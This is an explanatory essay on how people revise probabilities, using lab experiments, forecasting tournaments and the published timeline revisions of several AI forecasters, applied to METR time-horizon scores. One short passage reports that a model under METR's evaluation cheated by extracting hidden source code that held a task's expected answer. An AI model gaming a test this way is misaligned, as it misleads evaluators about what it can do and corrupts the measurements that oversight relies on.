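In the classic experiment, a researcher shows people two bags of poker chips. One holds 60% red chips and 40% blue, and the other holds the reverse. The researcher picks a bag at random, draws some chips from it, and asks how likely the bag is to be the mostly red one. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 8 red chips and 4 blue ones, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5:1, which is a probability of 84%.

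*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which people usually revised their probabilities less than Bayes' rule required, an error known as conservatism. The error was equally severe whatever probability people started from and however much data they had seen, but it was smaller when each piece of data was less informative. When their pay depended on their answers, people learned more and their answers varied less from person to person.

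Some conservatism may be reasonable distrust. The 84% figure assumes that the researcher chose the bag at random and reported the chips honestly. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the draws were meaningless, with red and blue equally likely from either bag, should answer 77%. A forecaster who suspects that a developer trained on the test questions has the same reason to revise a forecast less than the published score implies.

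### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Other experiments from the same period found people jumping to conclusions from very little data. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) reconciled the two results by separating the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). Griffin and Tversky found that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

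Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and it comes up heads in 4 of 5 flips. Another coin of the same kind comes up heads in 32 of 60. Most people find the first result more convincing because 80% heads is more striking than 53%. But only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters here. That difference is 3 for the first coin, which gives a 93% probability that it favors heads, and 4 for the second, which gives 97%. Experiments that found people revising too little, known as conservatism, mostly used large samples, which people underweight, while those that found people jumping to conclusions mostly used small ones.

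A surprising model release tends to be strong evidence with little weight. The 40-hour score is four times the previous best, but it comes from one model and depends heavily on a few long tasks. With scatter of 0.75 doublings, two independent models that each scored 26 hours would favor the fast trend as much as one model that scored 40, with a likelihood ratio of 3.0 in both cases. Griffin and Tversky's result suggests that the 40-hour score would persuade more people.

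### Detecting a change of regime

The pace of AI progress can change, unlike the contents of a bag of chips, which makes updating harder. Massey and Wu (2005) studied a laboratory version of this problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer draws balls from a mostly red urn, but before any draw it may switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants see each ball and estimate the probability that the switch has happened. They know how different the two urns are and how likely a switch is before each draw.

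Both facts greatly affect the right answer. Suppose the first ball is blue. If one urn is 60% red and the other 60% blue, and the chance of a switch is 2%, the probability that a switch has happened is 3%. If the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20%, that probability is 69%.

Massey and Wu proposed that people react mainly to the signals they see and neglect the system that produced them, which they called system neglect. If so, people should be most prone to overreact when signals are noisy and changes are rare, and to underreact when signals are precise and changes are common. Massey and Wu tested this in three studies at the University of Chicago.

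In the first, 40 people each judged 18 series of ten balls, under 12 combinations of urns and switching probabilities. After a blue ball in the most precise and unstable setting, Bayes' rule required a typical rise of 23 points, and people raised their estimates by 12. In the noisiest and most stable setting, it required about 6 points, and they moved by 2. The shortfall was much larger in the precise setting when measured in points, as system neglect predicts, but slightly smaller as a share of the required movement. People moved too little in 11 of the 12 settings. System neglect predicts where overreaction is relatively more likely, so the prediction can hold even when nobody overreacts.

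The other two studies give clearer support. In one, Massey and Wu chose the series so that the correct answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. The 32 participants still tended to answer too high in noisy, stable settings and too low in precise, unstable ones. In the other, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch of urns was more likely than not. In the noisiest and most stable setting, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most precise and unstable one, they waited until it was 90%. They also changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would have, although people in the first study had changed their answers too little. Massey and Wu suggest that people adjusting a number stay too close to their previous answer, which isn't possible when choosing between two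 colors.

Time horizons of the best models are noisy, and forecasters don't know how often the pace changes. The rarer lasting changes are, the less confident forecasters should be that the 40-hour score reflects one. Someone who neglects the system would react about the same whether changes were common or rare, and would therefore overreact most if they were rare. Massey and Wu told their participants how often changes happened and how noisy the signals were. AI forecasters have to estimate both, so they are probably more likely to neglect them.

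### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose that people usually know which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they assume its strength is close to that of typical evidence. As a result, people revise their probabilities too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

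In their first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw one card from one of two decks. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, by margins that ranged from almost nothing to about 95% against 5%. Augenblick and colleagues defined the strength of a card, *S*, as the size of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. They then calculated the strength that would have justified each person's answer. On average it was close to

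perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76.

People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest cards as about two-thirds as strong as they were. They revised by about the right amount when the likelihood ratio was about 1.8, which should move someone from 50% to 64%.

This helps explain why so many earlier experiments had found conservatism. Augenblick and colleagues cite the economist Daniel Benjamin's survey of 21 papers on this type of problem, which concludes that revising too little is by far the more common error. But all of those papers that gave people a single signal used one at least as informative as a chip from a 60/40 bag. Researchers had hardly tested the weak signals to which people overreact.

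The same pattern appeared in a second card experiment, in which the decks were not always equally likely at the start, and in a test with 500 basketball fans. The fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot, and Augenblick and colleagues compared their answers with estimates based on past games. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, and fans gave it 1.6 times the weight it deserved. They gave fourth-quarter baskets less than two-thirds of the right weight. In all these experiments, the pattern holds on average, but individuals varied widely.

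Applying the card players' curve to the invented case shows how large these errors might be. The forecaster starts with a probability of 30% and a scatter of 0.75 doublings.

| Score at month 4 | Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Card players' curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.5 | 18% | 18% |
| 20 hours | 1.2 | 35% | 36% |
| 40 hours | 3.0 | 57% | 53% |
| 80 hours | 7.4 | 76% | 66% |

If the 40-hour score is as imprecise as Claude Opus 4.6's, both methods give 43%. The errors are small unless the score is extreme. They are much smaller than the differences from changing the assumed scatter, so a forecaster would gain more by estimating the scatter well than by correcting for this bias.

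The curve may not apply to AI forecasting, however. In the basketball experiment, the fitted curve changes from overreaction to underreaction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for cards. Whether evidence counts as weak seems to depend on what people are used to seeing in that setting, and nobody has measured this for model releases.

Overreaction to weak evidence matters more when the evidence arrives in many pieces. Before METR posts a score, a forecaster may see demonstrations, users' impressions and minor benchmarks. Suppose 20 independent pieces of evidence each favor the fast trend with a likelihood ratio of 1.05. Together they should raise the probability of that trend from 30% to 53%. A forecaster who overreacted to each piece as much as participants in the card experiment overreacted to similarly weak cards would reach 72% before METR posted its score. The 72%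 figure extrapolates beyond what the experiment tested. When Augenblick and colleagues showed people several cards at once, people reacted less than they did to one card of the same total strength.

### Judging the trend and predicting the next score

These findings are compatible if people's reactions vary less than the strength of the evidence does, rather than being generally too large or too small. Someone who revises their probabilities by a moderate amount after every surprise will overreact to weak or noisy evidence and underreact to strong, precise evidence. Whether a study finds too much or too little revision then depends largely on what evidence the researchers chose.

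Whether people revise too much or too little also depends on what they are asked. In an experiment in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people underreacted to signals when judging the underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when predicting future outcomes, largely because they used different simplifying rules for the two tasks.

After the 40-hour score, the forecaster must both judge an underlying state (whether the fast trend is true) and predict an outcome (the month-8 model's score). Raising the probability of the fast trend to 57% may feel like too large a move. If one of the two trends is true, the forecaster's central estimate for the month-8 model should rise only from about 25 hours to about 30, well below the 40 hours they have just seen. Someone who extends the latest jump would expect 160 hours. The same person could therefore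 raise their probability of the fast trend too little and still predict far too high a score for the next model.

Surveys of economic forecasts suggest that the forecast horizon matters too. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that forecasters mostly overreact to news, especially at longer horizons and when the effects of news fade quickly. They are more likely to underreact at short horizons and when the effects persist. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy signals. Both results suggest that people are more likely to overreact to one noisy release in their dates for distant milestones than in their expectations for the next few months.

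### Experts who had stated their likelihoods

In an experiment with cards, the researcher knows the correct answer, but nobody does after a real event, so an expert who barely revises a probability can say that the event was weak evidence. In research for the book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock addressed this problem by asking experts on politics for their probabilities in advance. They said how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely various outcomes were if that view was right and if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked again about their confidence and compared the change with what their own likelihoods required.

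Suppose an expert is 70% confident in their own view and gives an outcome a 20% chance if they are right and a 60% chance if their rivals are. If the outcome occurs, the likelihood ratio is 1/3, so the expert's confidence should fall by 26 points, to 44%.

Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when an outcome surprised them, foxes moved their probabilities about 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end at 55% and a typical hedgehog at 65%. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in their view after the surprise.

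The experts gave reasons for not revising their probabilities. A summary by CXO Advisory lists three of the defenses that Tetlock cataloged: the expert was right except about the timing, the predicted outcome almost happened, or the expert was unlucky. AI forecasters can use the same defenses. For example, someone who predicted a breakthrough for last year can say that it is merely late.

Such defenses can be true. Experts may have stated their likelihoods carelessly, and a surprising outcome is a good reason to reexamine them, just as an extremely improbable score is a reason to doubt the assumed scatter. Some of the 41% shortfall among foxes could therefore reflect sensible reconsideration. But an expert who thought the outcome might come late should have allowed for that in the original likelihoods, and citing delay only afterward amounts to changing them to fit the result.

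The pattern of excuses suggests that many were self-serving. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied how experts reacted to claims that history had nearly gone another way. They rejected claims that would have undermined their theories but accepted ones that excused their failed predictions. Experts who most wanted simple, settled answers did this most. If the experts had only been correcting for luck, they would have applied the same standard in both cases.

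Tetlock's results predict that people with a favorite theory of AI progress will underreact to a surprising release, while several of the laboratory findings predict overreaction to noisy scores. The difference may come from what people have at stake. A forecaster who has publicly argued for slow progress has a reputation to protect, unlike someone guessing which deck a card came from, and is more likely to look for faults in a 40-hour score than in a 10-hour one.

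### Small steps in forecasting tournaments

If people err in both directions, the habits of the most accurate forecasters might show how to revise better. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions about world politics, from a tournament held from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed. The organizers calculated a Brier score for each day using each forecaster's latest probability, so an outdated forecast kept worsening the score until the forecaster changed it.

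Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people revised a forecast, how far they moved it on average, and how often they re-entered the same number. For example, someone who enters 25%, confirms it, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made revisions of 20 and 36 points, an average of 28. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first answer or make rare, large changes.

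Small revisions may be a sign of skill rather than its cause. The advantage of people who made small revisions came from their initial forecasts, and forecasters who start close to the right answer have less to correct. People who made small revisions also scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a forecasting tournament. A poor forecaster who started far from the right answer and made only small revisions would stay wrong for longer.

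The case that frequent revision itself improves forecasts is stronger. Frequent updaters looked at more information and improved their forecasts over time, as we would expect if revising often kept their forecasts current. But they were also more open-minded and more knowledgeable, and either trait could have helped them in other ways.

In an experiment within the tournament, the team gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction, according to a Scientific American article about the research. The trained group made smaller and more frequent revisions and was more accurate. Because the groups were random, the training must have caused both differences. Atanasov and colleagues found that smaller revisions statistically accounted for part of the gain in accuracy. But the training may also have taught people to make better first forecasts, which would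 have both reduced the size of their later revisions and improved their scores. To isolate the effect of revision size, an experimenter would have to assign it at random without teaching anything else.

Small revisions suit questions on which a little news arrives every day. METR publishes scores a few times a year, and a single score can justify a large revision. The forecaster who should move from 30% to 57% would gain nothing by moving in nine steps of 3 points, because they would be stating probabilities they knew were too low. Their expected Brier score would be about 0.07 worse for each day at 30% than for a day at 57%.

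### Testing a record without knowing the evidence

All the methods described so far require someone to know how strong the evidence was before they can judge a revision. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) describes a test that needs only the list of probabilities. The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

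The result follows from conservation of expected evidence. Let *p*₀ be today's probability and *p*₁ the next one, and write E for an average over everything that might happen. Since E[*p*₁] = *p*₀, the expected squared change is

E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀².

The expected fall in uncertainty is

*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] = *p*₀ − *p*₀² − E[*p*₁] + E[*p*₁²],

and because E[*p*₁] cancels *p*₀, this is the same quantity. Adding up the revisions extends the result to any length of time.

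The invented case gives a numerical check. When the forecaster was going to learn only whether the new model scored above 20 hours, they had a 32.7% chance of rising from 30% to 45.9% and a 67.3% chance of falling to 22.3%. Their expected movement is

0.327 × 0.159² + 0.673 × 0.077² = 0.012.

Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. It rises to 0.248 after a high score and falls to 0.173 after a low one. The average, weighted by the probability of each score, is 0.198, so the expected fall is also 0.012.

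Movement that exceeds the fall in uncertainty suggests overreaction. Suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 57%, 35%, 60% and back to 30% over a year of releases. The movement is 0.27, but uncertainty has not fallen. Too little movement suggests underreaction. Someone who climbs from 30% to 80% in ten steps of 5 points has a movement of only 0.025, while their uncertainty has fallen by 0.05, so they probably could have moved sooner.

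The test also explains part of the tournament result. A Bayesian who starts at 30% and revises until the answer is known has an expected total movement of 0.21, however many revisions they make. If the movement is spread evenly, each step is about 14 points with 10 revisions and about 6 points with 50. People who revise often will therefore tend to take smaller steps even if they are no more skilled, so Atanasov and colleagues had to separate the two habits statistically.

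Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler applied the test to betting prices from about 260,000 sporting events and to roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices moved too much well before the outcome, when a day's news is weak evidence about the final result. They moved too little or about the right amount close to the outcome, when news is more informative. The pattern was the same in the card and basketball experiments, where far less money was at stake. Market prices are not exactly anyone's beliefs, though, and neglecting prior probabilities can also cause too much movement. If AI forecasters behave like these markets, they will overreact to releases when the date in their forecast is years away and underreact when it is close.

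One person's record on a single question can't show whether they are a good Bayesian, because a Bayesian's movement equals their fall in uncertainty only on average. Suppose a forecaster rightly holds 30% and learns nothing until the thesis turns out true or false. If it is true, their probability rises by 70 points, for a movement of 0.49. If it is false, it falls by 30 points, for a movement of 0.09. Uncertainty falls by 0.21 in either case, so this perfect Bayesian appears to overreact if the thesis is true and underreact if it is false. Over many such forecasts, the average movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which matches the fall in uncertainty.

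For a claim that something will happen by a certain date, each uneventful month should lower the probability slightly. A good forecaster's record on such a claim will therefore usually show a long run of small decreases, even though this makes the forecaster look slow to accept bad news.

Detecting a moderate bias takes many forecasts. If someone's movement were typically 20% too high on theses like the 30% one, the average excess would reach two standard errors only after about 76 independent theses. Few people have full records of that many AI forecasts. Even those who do have much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would provide, because a single release like the 40-hour model would move most of their forecasts at once.

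## How well have forecasters of AI revised their forecasts?

The movement test can be used while a question is still open. Once the answer is known, comparing the old and new forecasts with what happened is a more direct test. AI forecasters published many revisions in 2025 and 2026, but almost all concern events that are still years away.

### Scoring a revision

For a probability, the gain from a revision is the amount by which it reduces the squared error. Let *p*₀ be the old probability and *p*₁ the new one, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

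gain = (*p*₀ − *o*)² − (*p*₁ − *o*)².

Someone who goes from 25% to 15% gains 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.16 if it does. If 15% is the right probability, the average gain is

0.85 × 0.04 − 0.15 × 0.16 = 0.01,

which is the square of the 10-point move. The same holds for any revision to a calibrated probability, so a small revision brings a tiny gain even when it is correct.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a revision was justified. Forecasters who lower the probability of an unlikely event will usually improve their score, whether or not they had a good reason. If forecasters made many revisions from 25% to 15% and were right to make them, their average improvement would be two standard errors above zero only after about 200 independent questions.

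One simple way to score a forecast of a number, such as a time horizon, is to count the doublings between the forecast and the result. If the median forecast was 24 hours and the result is 48 hours, the forecast missed by one doubling. A median date is harder to score because it may be many years away. But a forecaster who gives probabilities across a full range of dates also gives the probability that the event will happen by each earlier deadline, and we can score those as each deadline passes.

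The old and new forecasts must also concern the same quantity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared the year the group had once considered most likely, 2027, with a later median and reported the difference as a delay. The two main forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been 2028 and 2031 when the AI 2027 scenario came out.

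### Which questions have answers

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, revenue and risk ratings for the end of 2025 | Resolved |
| AI benchmarks in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Resolved |
| What *AI 2027* expected to happen in 2025 | Graded by its own authors |
| Longest time horizon at the end of 2026 | Resolves on December 31 |
| Full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 | Resolves on December 31 |
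| Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | Open |
| Median dates for AI that replaces programmers or experts | Open |
| AI's effect on society by 2040 | Open |

Most of the resolved questions have only one published forecast from each person or group, which is enough to judge their accuracy but not how well they revised. Forecasters have published revisions on the open questions, but the outcomes aren't known yet. Of the individual revisions discussed here, only Cotra's forecast of the year-end time horizon is close to having an outcome.

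Even that outcome may be disputed. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

There is no agreed judge of whether AI research has been fully automated. In September, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic while the company was developing Claude Opus 5.5, but METR did not intend to verify whether the company had crossed any particular threshold.

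### Greenblatt's forecast of automated AI research

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of AI fully automating AI research at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, just after GPT-5's release, Greenblatt lowered these to about 15% and 45% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

Greenblatt had thought that a time horizon of 8 hours by August was plausible, but GPT-5 reached only 2.3 hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but the improvement could have been a one-time jump when o3 came out. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. The 2029 forecast fell mainly because AI would first have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require horizons to double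 every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that only a 25% chance.

The 2033 forecast fell less because progress, though slower than the fastest scenarios required, was steady enough to make an early plateau less likely.

A reader asked whether Greenblatt was revising too much after a single release. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors, in which case GPT-5 was better evidence about the company's business than about the limits of the technology. Greenblatt replied, in the comments published by Redwood Research, that most of the revision did not come from GPT-5 and that the release was only the occasion for writing up the year's changes.

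The essay's reasons support that reply, since they cover the whole year's trend and several large training runs. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 came out about three months later and was well above Greenblatt's expectations, so he might have reached a different number if he had done the same review in December.

In 2026 Greenblatt revised his forecast in the opposite direction, mostly in February. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. A footnote gives 30% for a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. The figure for full automation itself is about 26%, almost the same as Greenblatt's original estimate.

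Greenblatt changed the forecast little when Opus 4.5 and an OpenAI coding model beat expectations, because some models should be well above the trend. Greenblatt made a larger change after Opus 4.6 also beat expectations and after seeing AI do software projects that would take a person months or years. AI could do these projects when it could easily check its own work. On such tasks the time horizon seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and Greenblatt admitted having expected only about 4 times. AI's poor judgment about what to try next was evidence for slower progress.

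When converted into odds, the first revision implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53 and the second implies 2.0. Both ratios correspond to weaker evidence than the invented 40-hour score.

The movement test gives an ambiguous answer. From 25% to 15% to 26%, the movement is

0.10² + 0.11² = 0.022,

while uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192, which suggests overreaction. But in August 2025 the same test would have suggested the opposite, because movement was then 0.01 and uncertainty had fallen by 0.06. For anyone below 50%, a fall in probability looks like underreaction and a rise looks like overreaction. The final excess of movement is 0.027, and two revisions of this size by a perfect Bayesian would typically produce an excess or shortfall of about 0.09.

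The 2029 question is still open, but the pace Greenblatt expected in August 2025 can be checked. With doublings every 170 days, GPT-5's 2.3 hours would have grown to about 15 hours by late November 2026, or 24 hours starting from its revised score of 3.6 hours. By then, the best models had reached about 40 hours, a working week. Greenblatt had also expected 2026 to be somewhat slower than 2025, but later expected it to be faster. METR's later estimate of a 1.4x acceleration across all developers supports that change. The August revision was defensible at the time, but it moved the forecast away from what happened next.

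### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, and added a little because the recent pace might have been faster. After Opus 4.6's score in February, Cotra guessed that the year-end figure would be above 100 hours.

Cotra distrusted the 12-hour score and relied more on results on individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra also argued that long projects break into shorter ones, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length, and the time horizon could start to grow much faster.

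On the figures available so far, Cotra's revision made her forecast slightly less accurate. A result of 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above her January median and at least 1.3 doublings below her revised one. It matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast, which therefore gave a 20% chance of a result at least that high.

The verdict could easily change, because a result of 49 hours would be equally far from both medians, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows from 40 hours to 49 in about a month. The error in any one model's estimated horizon is also far larger than that nine-hour difference.

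The revision looks better as a forecast of pace. Growth from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months, very close to the 3.6 months reported in November. The January median had implied more than 5.5 months. If the 40-hour figure is right, Cotra's revised forecast was too high mainly because its 12-hour starting point was too high, as METR's own checks had suggested it might be.

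Cotra also forecast a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. After the January forecast, several people, including some who expected faster progress than Cotra did, called this a bit high. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026; reposted copy), Cotra wrote that the figure seemed about right again after Opus 4.6.

Cotra could reasonably quadruple the time-horizon forecast and leave the forecast for automating research at 10%. The time horizon measures software work, and Cotra thought automating research would also take judgment and creativity, in which AI was still behind human researchers. A higher coding score is weak evidence about those. The criticism had also given Cotra a reason to go below 10%, and Opus 4.6 roughly offset it.

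METR judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, so the event forecast at 10% will probably not happen. If it doesn't, the 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 3% would have scored 0.0009. That difference is too small to show which forecaster was better calibrated.

### The AI Futures Project, April 2025 to August 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published their median dates for AGI more often than almost anyone. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, Kokotajlo moved his from about 2070 to 2027. Lifland moved his from 2060 to 2031 between 2021 and April 2025. Both then moved their dates later over the rest of 2025.

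| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models built for *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and early results from a new model |
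| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |

Some readers also took GPT-5 as evidence against the scenario. In the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% reliability was only 25 minutes, while one of the curves from *AI 2027* reached 4 hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about that curve, since the record at 80% reliability was still only an hour and a half in April 2026.

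Poor results from new models were not the main cause of the delay, however. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) states that improvements to the modeling changed the group's views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's settings, the new model put a superhuman coder, an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, five years later than the old one had. The group divided the five years roughly as follows:

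- 2 years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. The old model had ignored the way research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it also contained a bug.
- 1 year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- 1 year came from including the computing power needed for experiments.
- 1 year came from new parameter estimates, including 0.6 years because horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than expected.

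Lifland's published forecast moved less than the model's because it already allowed for unknown mistakes. The old model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had forecast 2030.

In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. It now focused on the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

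| Median date for the Automated Coder | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for the April change. They switched to METR's revised tasks and added new models, including Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Finally, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

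Opus 4.6 therefore influenced Kokotajlo's date in at least two ways, through the trend and the requirement. This counts the same evidence twice unless the model was more useful than expected from its score. Kokotajlo and his colleagues saw signs that it was in the rapid spread of coding agents. On a plain exponential trend with a 4-month doubling time, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months, a substantial part of the total change.

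By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's settings for a simple version, which assume that uplift is currently 2, that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full forecast also used time horizons and company revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates.

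That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the settings for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge they might have favored settings that confirmed their existing views. They also clarified in August that their dates assumed AI would advance as fast as technically possible, so part of the change since April may come from answering a different question.

The group's best evidence from actual outcomes is its grading of *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75%, and by August put it at 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

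The scenario was too fast, as the group had concluded in 2025, but the correction now looks too large. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was more than two years later than the date implied by progress at 75% of the scenario's pace. The group was right to fix the mistakes in the old model, but when a model has errors in both directions, fixing only some of them can make its forecasts worse. METR's November report suggested that the new model underestimated how much AI would help with research.

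### How groups of forecasters did

Groups have answered many more questions that are now resolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Cotra took part and came third. The starting values below include o3's scores where o3 had already changed the record.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Result |
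|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

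Most of the median benchmark forecasts were close. Some forecasters underestimated the Cybench score because they expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The revenue forecast missed by a wide margin, partly because it started from a figure that was four months out of date. Epoch AI calculates that the same reasoning, starting from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, would have given at most about $19 billion.

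Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to all three questions.

People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range dates to believe, since people who agree on next year's results can still disagree about how much the scores matter.

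Other groups underestimated progress more consistently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

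The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

That miss is only weak evidence of a leap in ability. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved problems. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three, so five is two more than their combined total. The experts were still wrong about the number they had been asked to predict.

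In a new survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, for which the record was then 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, the pace of METR's original trend.

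On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by no more than about 10% in the remaining seven and a half months, and METR's November update makes that very unlikely.

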